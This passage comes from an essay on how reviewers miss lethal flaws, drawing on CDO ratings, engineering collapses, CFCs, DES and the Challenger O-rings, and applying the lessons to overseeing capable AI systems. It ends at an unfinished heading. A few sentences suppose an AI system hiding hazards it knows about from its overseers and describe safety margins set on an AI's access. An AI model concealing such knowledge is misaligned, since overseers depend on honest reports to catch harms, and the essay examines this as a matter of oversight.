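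*Collateral Damage* (Cordell, Huang and Williams, 2012) reports that in early 2007, most forecasters expected losses of 3 to 5% on subprime pools. Losses of 8% were enough to wipe out the BBB claims. By the end of 2009, lenders were foreclosing on about 16% of subprime mortgages, and another 25% were behind on payments. The paper estimates that investors would lose $420 billion of the $641 billion they had put into these CDOs. Even the senior AAA claims lost 55% of their value on average, and the junior AAA claims lost 80%.

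MacKenzie found that only a few AAA claims on the original mortgage pools had defaulted by the time he wrote. The same agencies rated both layers and the same houses backed them, so falling house prices alone can't explain why the AAA ratings failed so much worse in the second layer.

A second agency's rating gave investors little protection. *Credit Rating Crisis* (2009) reports that two or three agencies had rated more than 80% of the claims it examined, and that claims with only one rating were more likely to be downgraded. But *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, by Griffin, Nickerson and Tang, found that AAA claims rated by both Moody's and Standard & Poor's, the two largest agencies, defaulted more often than those rated by one. The two agencies' correlation assumptions often differed, but they were close enough that products rated mostly AAA could be built from BBB claims.

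### Slips and shared assumptions

The false assumption did far more harm than the slips. Investors' losses on mortgage CDOs were about 70 times JPMorgan's loss, and those losses helped cause a worldwide recession. In the debt paper, the formula that dropped five countries did much less damage than the choices about which years to include and how to weight the data.

Anyone who independently repeats a calculation has a fair chance of finding a slip in it. But if the calculation rests on a false assumption, repeating it gives the same wrong answer and makes everyone more confident in it. The assumption about mortgages also affected hundreds of CDOs at once, while the error in JPMorgan's formula affected one portfolio.

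Three famous cases can't show that faulty assumptions are generally worse than slips, because a slip that inspectors catch in time, like the billion-dollar one, never becomes famous.

### Whether the mortgage flaw was hidden or unwelcome

Some people foresaw problems. In 2005, analysts at the investment bank Lehman Brothers warned that ratings of new BBB subprime claims could fall if house price growth merely slowed to 5% a year. The hedge fund manager John Paulson made billions of dollars by betting against subprime mortgages. Cordell and colleagues also reject the common excuse that investors lacked information, because investors could get data on most of the individual loans.

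The agencies had reasons not to look too closely, because the banks that created the securities paid for the ratings and could take their business elsewhere. One of MacKenzie's interviewees said that a correlation of 0.5 would have made CDOs built from BBB claims unprofitable. Griffin and Tang found in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* that the AAA portion of CDOs was on average 12.1% larger than the rating agency's own model implied, so the ratings were too generous even by the standard of that faulty model.

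But there is also good evidence that many experts honestly missed the flaw. Standard & Poor's appears to have borrowed the 0.3 from its treatment of companies in the same industry, where some people considered it too cautious. A study of mortgage losses between 1995 and 2002 had found an average correlation of only 0.06. MacKenzie found nobody who clearly foresaw that 0.3 would be much too low. The banks that issued the worst-performing CDOs, including Citigroup and UBS, had kept large amounts of the supposedly safest claims and lost billions on them. They would hardly have kept those claims if they had understood the risk.

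Both explanations are partly right, because they concern different things. Weak lending and high house prices were visible to anyone who looked, and people dismiss visible warnings in many fields besides finance. The error in the correlation assumption was subtle, because the assumption looked reasonable to competent specialists and past data supported it, but the right test could expose it. Around 2006, some CDO specialists at one agency modelled the mortgages underneath the securities, out of curiosity, and got a correlation of about 0.8. They never wrote it up, because they knew their method was crude and rating these CDOs was not their job.

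At the agencies, one group rated the mortgage pools, and another took those ratings as given when it rated the CDOs. A single group rated both layers of a similar product made from corporate debt. That group combined all the underlying debts and recalculated the risk, which revealed when the same company's debt appeared in several places. This made the product less profitable, and its market stayed far smaller.

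## Engineering designs that looked sound and were not

The worst error in the mortgage ratings lay between two groups of analysts, each of which checked its own layer. Engineers divide their work similarly. One firm designs a building, another draws and makes the steel parts, and a public authority approves the plans. When a building fails, investigators can weigh the wreckage and load copies of the broken parts until they break, so they can often find exactly what the reviewers missed.

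### The Hyatt Regency walkways

On 17 July 1981, two suspended walkways fell into the crowded atrium of the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City. The collapse killed 114 people according to the Online Ethics Center's *Hyatt Regency Walkway Collapse*, or 113 according to the National Bureau of Standards' *Investigation of the Kansas City Hyatt Regency Walkways Collapse* (1982).

In the approved plans, the second-floor walkway hung directly below the fourth-floor one, on the same long steel rods. Each rod ran from the roof through a beam of the upper walkway and down to the lower one. A nut under each beam supported only that beam's walkway. The company that made the steelwork then replaced each long rod with two shorter ones. One hung the upper walkway from the roof, and the other hung the lower walkway from the upper walkway's beam. The nut under the upper beam now had to support both walkways.

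Suppose two people of equal weight hang from the same rope, each holding it with their own hands. If the lower one holds the upper one's ankles instead, the rope still carries the same weight, but the upper one's hands carry twice as much.

Under the crowd load that the building code told designers to assume, each connection between a beam and a rod would have carried about 20.3 kips (thousands of pounds) in the original plans. After the change, the upper connections would have carried 40.7 kips. The code required connections to hold at least 1.67 times the design load, which meant 33.9 kips for each connection in the original plans and 68 for the upper ones after the change. From tests on copies, the Bureau's engineers estimated that the original connection would have held about 20.5 kips, and that those in the hotel could hold 18.6 on average.

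The design was therefore too weak even before anyone changed it. But the walkways were far from full that evening. They held about 63 people, and the heaviest load on any upper connection was about 21.4 kips. With the original rods, that load would have been roughly half as large.

| | Original rods (about 11 kips to hold) | Changed rods (about 21.4 kips to hold) |
|---|---|---|
| Connection as designed | Holds: limit about 20.5 kips | Fails: limit about 18.6 kips |
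| Connection that met the code for the original plans | Holds: limit 33.9 kips | Holds: limit 33.9 kips |

The walkways would have stayed up that night if only one of the mistakes had been made, but with both, the connections could barely support the walkways' own weight.

The contractor, the structural engineer and the architect all stamped the drawings that showed the shorter rods. The change looked minor because the walkways weighed the same and hung from the same beams. The connection was not one of the types suggested in the steel industry's manual, and the Bureau concluded that without tests or a proven method of calculation, nobody could be reasonably certain of its strength. BTW Media, in a later account, also blamed unclear responsibilities. A year of normal use gave no clear warning. The walkways sagged by about half an inch under their own weight, and the investigators doubted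 that anyone who noticed would have worried.

### The Sleipner A platform

In August 1991, a Norwegian company was lowering the concrete base of a gas platform, Sleipner A, into a fjord to fit the deck on top. Water rushed into one of the four legs, and within minutes the base sank in 230 metres of water, though nobody died. The base had cost 1.3 billion kroner ($194 million), according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Substructure Sinking May Delay Sleipner Gas* (1991).

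The base was a cluster of 24 hollow concrete cells. Seawater filled the small triangular gaps between them and pressed outwards on the walls. The designers calculated the forces in those walls using finite element analysis, in which a computer divides a structure into small blocks and works out how each one pushes on its neighbours. If the blocks are too large or badly shaped, the answer can be wrong even when the program works correctly.

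The Norwegian research institute SINTEF found that the analysis had underestimated the shear forces, which make one part of a wall slide past the next, by 47%. Canadian Consulting Engineer's *Failure of an Offshore Platform* explains that the wall that failed had no stirrups, the steel loops that resist shear, because of this error. Some other reinforcing bars were also too short. If they had been about half a metre longer, the wall could have withstood about another 20 metres of water, even without stirrups. Ivar (1997) therefore attributes the loss to two simultaneous errors, one in the analysis and one in the arrangement of the steel.

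To find the first error, a reviewer would have had to doubt the computer's output. Comparing the steel in the drawings with the forces in that output would not have revealed the error, because the designers had provided steel for those forces. Finding it would not have required exceptional knowledge. Ramsay Maunder Associates' *NBC Number 06* (2016) points out that an engineer can often predict from experience where the critical points in such a structure will be, so a rough hand calculation might have exposed the problem. After the accident, a more careful computer analysis predicted that the wall would fail at a depth of 62 metres, close to the 65 metres at which it had failed.

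There is little serious doubt about the cause of the Sleipner sinking. Two investigations reached the same main conclusion, and Draugen Industriminne's *The Sleipner sinking and Draugen* (2018) reports that the builder confirmed it by testing eight full-scale sections.

### The Citicorp Center

The 59-storey Citicorp Center in New York stands on four columns, placed at the middle of each side instead of at the corners. In 1978, soon after its completion, a student asked the chief engineer, William LeMessurier, about its resistance to wind. Engineers Ireland identifies her as Diane Hartley, who was studying architecture at Princeton. According to NIST, he replied that the city's building code required him to consider only winds that hit a flat side. But the question led him to review the wind-tunnel results, and he concluded that winds striking a corner could overload the building's diagonal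 braces.

The journalist Joe Morgenstern, who made the story public in 1995, reported that corner winds raised the force in some braces by 40% but the force on their joints by 160%. The force on the joints rose more because the wind pulls on a brace while the building's weight squeezes it, and the joint has to resist only the difference. If the wind pulls with a force of 100 and the weight squeezes with 75, the joint has to hold 25. If the wind's pull rises by 40% to 140, the joint has to hold 65, which is 160% more. The steel contractor had also replaced the planned welded joints with weaker bolted ones, and LeMessurier's office had accepted them without considering corner winds.

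Workers secretly strengthened the braces at night while tenants used the building by day. Hurricane Ella approached on 1 September, before they had finished, but veered away.

Engineers at NIST have since questioned whether corner winds were the danger. Park, Duthinh and colleagues (2019), in *Wind Effects on a Tall Building with Square Cross-Section*, recalculated the forces on a very similar tower using public wind-tunnel data and modern methods. Duthinh, in *Blown away*, reports that winds on a flat side strain the building more than corner winds do. Duthinh (2020) adds that the combinations of wind loads that caused the alarm in 1978 are too rare to matter in practice. These studies don't prove that the bolted joints were strong enough, because a weak joint might also fail in a wind on a flat side. But if Duthinh is right, the famous rescue dealt with a much smaller danger than the building's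 engineer believed.

LeMessurier was probably still right to order the repairs, given how little they cost compared with a collapse. His case is weaker evidence of a hidden lethal flaw than people usually assume, but it shows how long competent engineers can remain uncertain about an unusual design, even after the building is finished.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing fitted the 737 MAX with larger engines, which tended to push the nose up when the wings were already at a steep angle to the oncoming air. To counter this, Boeing added MCAS, software that moved part of the tail to push the nose down. A high reading from a single angle sensor was enough to activate it. If the pilots corrected the movement and the reading stayed high, MCAS acted again five seconds later.

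*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the American accident investigators at the NTSB, reports that Boeing rated the hazard of MCAS acting when it should not as "major", two levels below "catastrophic", because it assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it immediately. Boeing had tested pilots in a simulator by making the tail move as MCAS would move it, but it had not simulated the sensor failure that could trigger MCAS. A faulty sensor would also have shaken the captain's control column, which warns that the plane is about to stall, and set off alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed.

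In 2016 Boeing revised MCAS on the 737 MAX to improve the plane's handling at low speed. Boeing kept the same hazard rating after pilots tried the new version in a simulator, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepted the assessment. The assumptions behind it followed the FAA's own guidance, and Boeing used them for all its aircraft.

On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX took off from Jakarta with one sensor reading about 20 degrees higher than the other. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The pilots countered it each time until the last few, and all 189 people on board died. The assumption about pilots had some basis, because a different crew had faced the same fault on the plane's previous flight, switched off the motor that moved the tail and landed safely.

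Nine days after the first 737 MAX crash, the FAA told pilots how to recognise the fault and which switches would turn off the trim motor, but this was not enough to make the plane safe. In March 2019 a sensor failed on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, and the recorded data suggest that the crew used those switches. The plane was still badly out of balance, and they seem to have turned the motor back on. MCAS then pushed the nose down again, and 157 people died.

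The investigators concluded that Boeing had not allowed for the effect of several alerts at once. They also noted that a 2002 joint study by the FAA and the industry had found no available method for estimating how likely people were to make mistakes with a particular design.

### Flaws that lie between the checks

In all four cases, reviewers could confirm something true about the design without finding the problem.

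| Design | What a reviewer could confirm | What the check left out |
|---|---|---|
| Hyatt Regency | The walkways still hung from rods of the same kind | One nut now held up two walkways |
| Sleipner A | The steel suited the calculated forces | The calculated forces were too small |
| Citicorp Center | The design considered the winds named in the code | Corner winds and bolted joints together |
| 737 MAX | Pilots could cope when the tail moved by itself | The same fault set off other alarms |

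Checking each part separately misses most of the ways a design can go wrong. A machine with 20 parts needs 20 checks, but it has 190 pairs of parts that might affect each other. Reviewers can't examine every pair with equal care, so they use experience to judge which ones matter. A late change can make that experience misleading, because reviewers have already approved the parts and tend to look only at what is new.

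Dividing the work also makes it easy for each person to think that somebody else has checked an assumption. Boeing could point to the FAA's guidance on how pilots respond, and the FAA could rely on Boeing's tests, but neither had tested pilots with all the alarms sounding.

The missing checks were simple, which is some reason for optimism. Anyone who asked what the upper nut was holding could have worked out that its load had doubled. Boeing could have repeated its simulator test with a faulty sensor. Like the missing check in Heartbleed, these flaws were subtle until somebody raised the right objection, so a good AI critic might have made them obvious. The Citicorp case is less encouraging, because experts still disagree about the objection more than 40 years later.

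### A safety case that assumed safety

A safety case is supposed to expose such gaps by bringing together the whole argument that a system is safe. The British air force had one for the Nimrod, a patrol aircraft that had been flying for more than 30 years. On 2 September 2006, soon after refuelling in the air over Afghanistan, a Nimrod caught fire and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had leaked onto a pipe heated to about 400 degrees.

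*The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), the official inquiry, called the Nimrod's safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". The safety case had taken nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified". The review's summary, in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, shows that the fire risk that destroyed the aircraft was in both groups. BAE still gave the impression at handover meetings that it had finished the work.

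The people involved generally assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for so long. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, says that people writing military safety cases tended to argue that an aircraft was safe instead of looking for what could make it unsafe. They gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones, and auditors checked whether they had followed the procedure, not whether the argument was any good. Very few of the people who flew and maintained the Nimrod knew it had a safety case.

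Unlike the doubled load at the Hyatt, the Nimrod's flaw was not especially subtle. Most engineers would recognise the danger of fuel near a very hot pipe in a compartment with no system to put out fires. Crews had reported fuel leaks for decades, but people had come to treat them as normal, as NASA did with shuttle damage before the Challenger and Columbia disasters. The hazard was even on BAE's list, but a blatant flaw can pass review if the reviewers are looking for reasons to approve.

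Haddon-Cave still considers safety cases invaluable when people use them properly. He recommended renaming them "risk cases" and having the equipment's operators help write them. It is hard to say whether safety cases generally make things safer, since Habli, Alexander and Hawkins found little empirical evidence of their benefits. Developers who propose safety cases for powerful AI systems are therefore borrowing a method that has a plausible rationale, but nobody has measured how often it catches errors.

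### How rarely approved designs fail

Suppose ten approved designs later kill people. Reviewers may have received ten lethal designs and caught none, or received 1,000 and caught 990. Investigations of the ten failures would look the same either way, so they can show that lethal flaws can pass review, but not what share of them do.

The overall record is very good. Arnold Barnett of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a colleague estimated in 2024 that an airline passenger boarding a flight between 2018 and 2022, a period that includes both 737 MAX crashes, had about a one in 13.7 million chance of dying. In 1968–77 the chance was about one in 350,000. Wesley Cook, then at Utah State University, estimated in 2014 that about one American bridge in 4,700 collapses each year, but floods are the leading cause and design errors account for only a small share.

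European design rules for ordinary buildings aim for a chance of roughly one in a million per year that a main structural part will fail. That figure allows for unusually strong winds and unusually weak steel but not for gross human mistakes like those at the Hyatt, so it doesn't show how many such mistakes get past reviewers.

A bad design can also go unnoticed because it rarely fails. The 737 MAX had two fatal crashes in well under a million flights, many times the rate of other modern airliners, but it had carried passengers for more than a year before the first one.

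### What margins and experience add

Good reviewing is only part of the reason for this record. Safety margins also protect people from mistakes that nobody has found. With a margin of 1.67, a part will still hold if the designer's estimate of the load is up to 40% too low. Investigators mostly see the errors that were too large for the margin, like the doubled load at the Hyatt. Many buildings that will never fall down probably contain smaller errors.

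Margins work best when a designer can measure both the load and the strength, but a designer can't apply a factor of 1.67 to a pilot's chance of recognising a fault. Engineers can protect against such faults in other ways, for instance by requiring two sensors to agree before software moves the tail, but they first have to realise that one sensor might be wrong.

Building codes and standard parts also save reviewers from judging everything from scratch. Many of their rules are lessons from earlier failures, so a reviewer can rely on other engineers' experience. That experience helps much less with a design unlike the earlier ones. New York's code could be read as requiring calculations only for wind hitting a flat side of a building, and its writers had little reason to consider a tower with no columns at its corners. Similarly, the rules of the 1930s did not protect the unusually flexible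 Tacoma Narrows Bridge, which a moderate wind destroyed in 1940.

Experience with a design applies only to the conditions in which people gained it. Many of the Nimrod's 30 years in the air came before the heavy use of the late 1990s and early 2000s, and the aircraft had aged since those early years. Boeing's assumptions about pilots had worked for earlier aircraft, but MCAS could act repeatedly while the crew was dealing with several alarms at once.

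A superhuman AI system's most valuable designs may be the ones engineers have the least experience with. Overseers could ask it to keep to familiar materials and methods, so that existing codes and margins would still apply, but they would lose some of the benefit of its ability. If they accept a new design, they can allow for more harm than they expect, much as engineers add a margin for uncertain loads. Buhl and colleagues do this by assuming that every error by an AI doing research is as harmful as the AI's restricted access allows. Overseers can set such a margin without finding the flaw, but they need to know the limits of what the system can affect.

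## Harms that nobody had a concept for

In the failures described so far, somebody could usually have found the flaw with a known test. Heartbleed's reviewer knew that programs should check the data they receive, and Boeing's engineers knew that sensors fail. But reviewers can also apply every test they know, get the right answer each time and still approve something dangerous, because nobody knows that kind of hazard exists. Safety margins don't solve this, since an engineer can leave a margin for a load she may have underestimated but not for a kind of load she has never heard of.

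*Late lessons from early warnings* (Harremoës, Gee and colleagues, 2001) collects 14 histories of environmental and health hazards for the EU's European Environment Agency. The closing chapter, the agency's *Twelve late lessons*, distinguishes risk, uncertainty and ignorance. Under risk, people know the possible outcomes and can estimate how likely each one is. Under uncertainty, they have no sound basis for such estimates. Under ignorance, they have not thought of some of the outcomes.

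### Chlorofluorocarbons and the ozone layer

Refrigerators of the 1920s used poisonous gases such as sulphur dioxide and methyl chloride, and leaks sometimes killed people. Around 1930, the American inventor Thomas Midgley introduced chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) as a safe replacement. He breathed in some of the gas in front of an audience and blew out a candle with it to show, correctly, that it was neither poisonous nor flammable. Manufacturers later also used CFCs in spray cans and insulating foam.

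Almost nothing near the ground breaks down CFCs, and this stability seemed to make them even safer. The Conversation's *What are ozone depleting substances* says scientists thought they were harmless in the atmosphere and useful for tracking how air moves around the world. In 1973, the British scientist James Lovelock and his colleagues reported finding CFCs in the air over the Atlantic and wrote that the gases posed "no conceivable hazard".

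A year later Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, conceived of one. Their theory had four steps:

1. CFCs last long enough to drift up to the stratosphere, where a layer of ozone absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light.
2. The ultraviolet light there is strong enough to break a chlorine atom off a CFC molecule.
3. The chlorine takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, turning the ozone into ordinary oxygen.
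4. The chlorine then loses that oxygen atom to another loose one, and is free to attack more ozone.

A single chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. In 1930 scientists knew the ozone layer existed, but nobody knew that traces of chlorine could deplete it.

The United States and a few other countries banned most CFC spray cans in the late 1970s, but other uses continued. In May 1985, Joe Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone over Antarctica had thinned by nearly 50% (Modern Building Services, *Scientist whose work led to phase out of CFCs dies*). Even the people who had worried about CFCs did not expect this, because the theory had predicted a slow, modest loss around the world. The theory had left out chemistry on the surface of polar clouds, which Susan Solomon and colleagues proposed in 1986. Research flights confirmed the role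 of chlorine in 1987, and 24 countries signed the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to control CFCs, that September.

According to RealClimate, a website run by climate scientists, NASA's satellite had already measured the loss, but the well-known story that its software threw the readings away is only partly true. The software flagged any reading below 180 Dobson units, the standard measure of the ozone overhead, because nobody had observed a value below 200 before 1983. When NASA's scientists began processing the October 1983 data in August 1984, they noticed the many flags and looked for ground measurements to compare. The only Antarctic measurements publicly available at the time came from the South Pole and showed a normal value of about 300, but they were wrong because the operators had read the wrong channels on their instrument.

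By December 1984, NASA's team trusted the low readings enough to submit them to a conference to be held the following August, but the British paper came out first. A scientist at a Japanese station had also presented low values in 1984. According to a reader's comment on the RealClimate article, people at the meeting told him to check his calibration. That was reasonable advice, since a reading that nobody can explain usually means the instrument is faulty.

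### Diethylstilbestrol

British chemists first made diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic form of the hormone oestrogen, in 1938. American regulators approved it for use in pregnancy in 1947. Doctors gave it to millions of pregnant women, mainly to prevent miscarriage, and their babies generally looked healthy.

By 1970, doctors in Boston had seen several girls and young women with a vaginal cancer that normally affects much older women. One patient's mother mentioned that she had taken DES while pregnant, so the doctors asked the others. In 1971 they reported that seven of the eight patients' mothers had taken it, compared with none of the mothers of 32 women without the cancer. American regulators warned doctors that year not to give DES to pregnant women, and other countries followed over the next decade or so. Later studies estimated that about one in 1,000 exposed daughters develops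 this cancer, and found that many had trouble conceiving or carrying a pregnancy.

A reviewer who asked whether DES worked would have had enough reason to reject it 18 years before anyone knew about the cancer. In 1953, a trial in Chicago with about 1,600 women found that the drug did not prevent miscarriages. The European Environment Agency says the trial data also showed harm, though people seem not to have realised this at the time. Companies kept marketing DES, and its use declined only gradually.

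### The Tacoma Narrows Bridge

The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State opened on 1 July 1940. Its main span was 853 metres long but only 12 metres wide, with shallow, solid girders along the sides. Its designers had calculated the sideways force of a steady wind and made the bridge strong enough to withstand several times the sideways force of the wind that destroyed it.

The deck rose and fell in the wind even before the bridge opened, and people nicknamed the bridge Galloping Gertie. Most of the engineers involved considered the motion a nuisance. On 7 November, in a wind of about 42 miles per hour (68 km/h), the deck began to twist instead, with one edge rising as the other fell. About an hour later the middle of the span dropped into the water. The only death was a dog left in a car.

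Engineers call this twisting flutter, and it doesn't need gusts that arrive in rhythm. When the deck tilts, the airflow pushes it further in the same direction. The deck springs back past level, and the air then pushes it the other way. Above a certain wind speed, each swing gains more energy from the wind than the structure can absorb, so the swings grow until something breaks. A calculation that treats the bridge as motionless can't reveal flutter, however carefully somebody checks it. Federal investigators concluded in 1941 that the bridge could safely resist all the static forces that designers usually considered. Engineers then began routinely testing models of long bridges in wind tunnels, and a wider, stiffer replacement opened in 1950.

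### Whether somebody already had the concept

| | CFCs | DES | Tacoma Narrows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduced | About 1930 | 1947, for use in pregnancy | July 1940 |
| First suspicion of the harm | 1974 | About 1970 | Spring 1940 |
| Strong evidence | 1985–87 | 1971 | November 1940 |
| Main response | Treaty in 1987 | Warnings and bans from 1971 | Wind-tunnel tests of later bridges |

A sceptic could say that before most disasters, somebody had the right idea but was ignored. The European Environment Agency accepts that this was often true. It distinguishes institutional ignorance, when the knowledge exists but doesn't reach the people who decide, from societal ignorance, when nobody has it.

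The objection is strongest for the bridge. Wind had wrecked several suspension bridges in the 19th century, and witnesses had described their decks heaving and twisting. By the 1930s aircraft engineers also had a mathematical theory of flutter, because it could tear the wings off planes. An aircraft engineer on the review panel might have asked whether wind could make the deck flutter.

DES is a mixed case. Experiments in the late 1930s showed that oestrogens could cause cancer in mice and that giving them to pregnant rats could deform their offspring's reproductive organs. The agency says that the effects on the next generation "came as a complete surprise", which seems too generous to the drug's supporters. Still, nobody appears to have predicted a cancer that would show up in healthy-looking children 15 or 20 years later.

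Only CFCs before 1974 look like a clear case of societal ignorance, though Harremoës and colleagues allow that people may have missed important clues even then. In 1974, scientists described the danger in a leading journal, so the slow response in the following years was a different kind of failure.

True ignorance may therefore be less common than these famous cases suggest. But a collection of histories about early warnings is more likely to include hazards that somebody warned about.

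### When the system knows more than its reviewers

Some writers on AI safety argue that a very capable system would work in fields people only partly understand, where something they had never heard of could kill them. This is a more specific version of Yudkowsky's point that an AI's outputs act through a partly unknown world. An overseer checks a proposal against a list of requirements, written or unwritten. Noticing that the list lacks something important may take more knowledge than meeting every requirement on it. Midgley showed with a simple demonstration that he had met the requirements of his day, but knowing to add "must not release chlorine in the stratosphere" would have taken decades of research in atmospheric chemistry.

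AI could also make such surprises more frequent. Suppose one new product in 10,000 has a serious harm of a kind nobody has imagined. If society adopts 100 new products a year, it will get one such harm a century on average. If AI systems raise the number of new products to 10,000 a year, it will get about one such harm a year, and several may be building up unnoticed at once.

The argument is weaker if the system knows about the danger. An honest AI system that understood the stratosphere could have warned Midgley, much as an aircraft engineer could have warned the bridge's designers. Overseers would have to ask the system about hazards not on their list, and its training would have to reward reporting such hazards. These measures wouldn't help if the system was hiding what it knew, or if it was as ignorant as everyone else.

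### The price of caution

Refusing everything that might have an unknown harm would also do damage. It would have kept people using poisonous refrigerants, for example. The European Environment Agency's second volume of case histories, *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), acknowledges that the first left out false alarms. It includes Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, which looks for cases in which governments acted against a danger that turned out not to exist.

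A review of 88 cases that somebody had called false alarms concluded that only four of them were false alarms. The four were a warning label on the sweetener saccharin, resistance to irradiated food, extra planting of maize in fear of a crop disease, and the American swine flu campaign of 1976. In about a third of the 88 cases the risk was real, and in another third the evidence was still unsettled.

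That campaign began after a new strain of flu infected 12 soldiers at a base in New Jersey, one of whom died. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country, and about 40 million people received the vaccine, but the epidemic never came. By mid-December doctors had reported 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, including six deaths. The disease was several times more common among vaccinated people, a side effect the planners had not expected, and officials suspended the programme. The vaccinations and compensation cost about $200 million.

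Hansen and Tickner's figures don't fully support their conclusion that fear of false alarms is misplaced. They counted a case as a false alarm only if a regulator had acted and later evidence gave at least 67% confidence that the danger was not real. Cambridge Network published an opinion piece objecting to this narrow definition. The scare over the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine didn't count, for example, because no government restricted the vaccine, although many parents refused it. If all the unsettled cases turned out to be false alarms, the total would rise from four to more than 30. The study also leaves out useful products that nobody launched because approval looked too slow or uncertain.

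### What a reviewer can do without the concept

Delay helps only if somebody is likely to learn something relevant in the meantime. If doctors had waited for the 1953 trial before giving DES to pregnant women, they would have had no reason to start. At Tacoma, an engineering professor was already testing models, and he had suggested ways to steady the bridge only days before it fell. Closing the bridge until workers had made those changes might have saved it. But testing refrigerators for ten more years from 1930 would have revealed nothing about the ozone layer.

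Small trials have a similar limit. A scale model in a wind tunnel can show flutter because it moves much as the bridge does. A trial of CFCs in one city would have shown no damage, because the damage depended on how much the whole world released over decades. About 840 of the women in the Chicago trial took DES, so they would have had roughly 400 daughters. At a risk of one in 1,000, the chance that none of those daughters would have developed the cancer is about 67%, even if the researchers had followed them for 20 years. Regular examinations would have been more likely to reveal harm, because milder abnormalities were much more common.

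People are protected from more kinds of surprise if they can stop and undo what they have started. The authorities could close the bridge when it began to twist, which is largely why nobody died. Doctors could stop prescribing DES, but that did not help children who had already been exposed. CFCs were the worst case, because one of the most common stays in the air for about a century on average. Roughly 60% of what is there today will still be there in 50 years.

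A reviewer in 1930 could have known some of this. The European Environment Agency points out that CFCs were new, long-lasting and certain to spread, so any problem they caused would take many years to go away. These properties show how bad an unknown harm could become, though not whether a substance is harmful, since plenty of new, long-lasting materials have done no great damage. The potential scale of the harm would have justified treating a sealed refrigerator differently from a spray can, which releases all its gas. The distinction would only have slowed the damage, because refrigerators leak and people throw them away.

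People discovered two of the three harms by monitoring for anything unusual. Farman's group had measured ozone at its Antarctic base since 1957, according to EBSCO's *Researchers Discover a Hole in the Ozone Layer*, long before anyone suspected CFCs. That record made the fall in ozone unmistakable. The DES cancer stood out because it was rare in young women. If the drug had caused the same number of cases of a common cancer, doctors might never have linked them to it. Monitoring gave no useful protection at Tacoma, where everyone could see the bridge moving but few thought it could fall.

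The official considering the plan for sterile insects could apply some of this without knowing that the wild pollinator exists. The gene is new, it spreads by itself, and nobody can remove it once it is released. He could therefore ask for a version that dies out after a few generations, and have people monitor all the local insects, not only the pest. The ministry would have to keep releasing insects and paying for them, but it could stop the releases if the orchards began to suffer.

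## Disasters whose warning signs were seen and dismissed

The Tacoma Narrows Bridge showed visible warning signs for months before it collapsed. Barry Turner, a British sociologist, found similar histories when he studied official inquiries into accidents in Britain. In *Man-Made Disasters* (1978), he argued that a disaster usually has an incubation period, when events that conflict with people's beliefs about a hazard build up but nobody notices or understands them, until something happens that nobody can explain away.

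Turner (1976), in *The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters*, found that three disasters had in common rigid beliefs within institutions, neglect of complaints from outsiders, and "decoys", lesser problems that drew attention away from the real one. One of the three was at Aberfan in Wales, where a heap of colliery waste slid onto a school in 1966 and killed 144 people, most of them children. Local officials had warned the National Coal Board about the heap years before. But they were mainly worried about very wet waste, and their concern eased when the Board stopped tipping it. The Board kept adding other waste to the heap.

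### Damage to the shuttle's O-rings

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Each of its two booster rockets was a stack of steel segments. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint, the second as a backup in case the first failed. The designers did not expect hot gas to damage either ring.

The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident traced the problem to 1977, when a pressure test showed that the booster joint opened slightly under load instead of closing. An engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, wrote that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable". Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, did not think the opening would cause significant problems, and NASA flew the shuttle with the same basic joint.

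| Flight | What engineers found | What managers did |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Hot gas had eaten 1.3 mm into a main ring | Left it out of the safety review for the next flight |
| February 1984 | Gas had damaged main rings in two joints | Accepted that it could happen again |
| January 1985 | Soot had passed main rings on the coldest launch so far, and heat had reached a backup ring | Called the condition undesirable "but acceptable" |
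| April 1985 | A main ring had lost 4.3 mm and never sealed, and gas had eaten into its backup | Imposed a formal constraint on launches, then waived it for every later flight |

After the 1984 flight, Thiokol calculated that gas could erode a ring by at most 2.3 mm. A laboratory test had shown that a ring would still seal with 2.4 mm missing. The original design allowed no damage to the rings, but managers now accepted any damage below the calculated maximum, which left a margin of about 5%.

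The ring that failed in April 1985 lost nearly twice that maximum. It came from a different type of joint, near the rocket's nozzle. Managers concluded that the ring had been faulty from the start and that the leak test before launch had used too little pressure to reveal the fault, so they raised the test pressure. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, later suggested that if the calculation was wrong for one type of joint, managers should have doubted it for the other.

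The leak test for the O-rings in the shuttle's booster rockets contributed to the problem. Technicians blew air between the two rings in a joint, and at higher pressures the air made holes in the protective putty. Jets of hot gas could then pass through the holes. Only one of the first nine flights had damage in the joints between segments, but more than half the flights had it after the test pressure for those joints rose to its final level. NASA and Thiokol knew about this side effect but kept the higher pressure because a test at lower pressure could miss a bad ring.

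In July 1985 Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Thiokol, warned in a memo that a similar failure between segments could cause "loss of human life". Thiokol set up a team to redesign the joint, but the team's members complained of delays. In December, at Marshall's request, Thiokol asked NASA to stop listing the O-ring damage as an open problem, although nobody had solved it. The Thiokol engineer who recommended this told the commission he did it because somebody had asked him to.

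### The night before the launch

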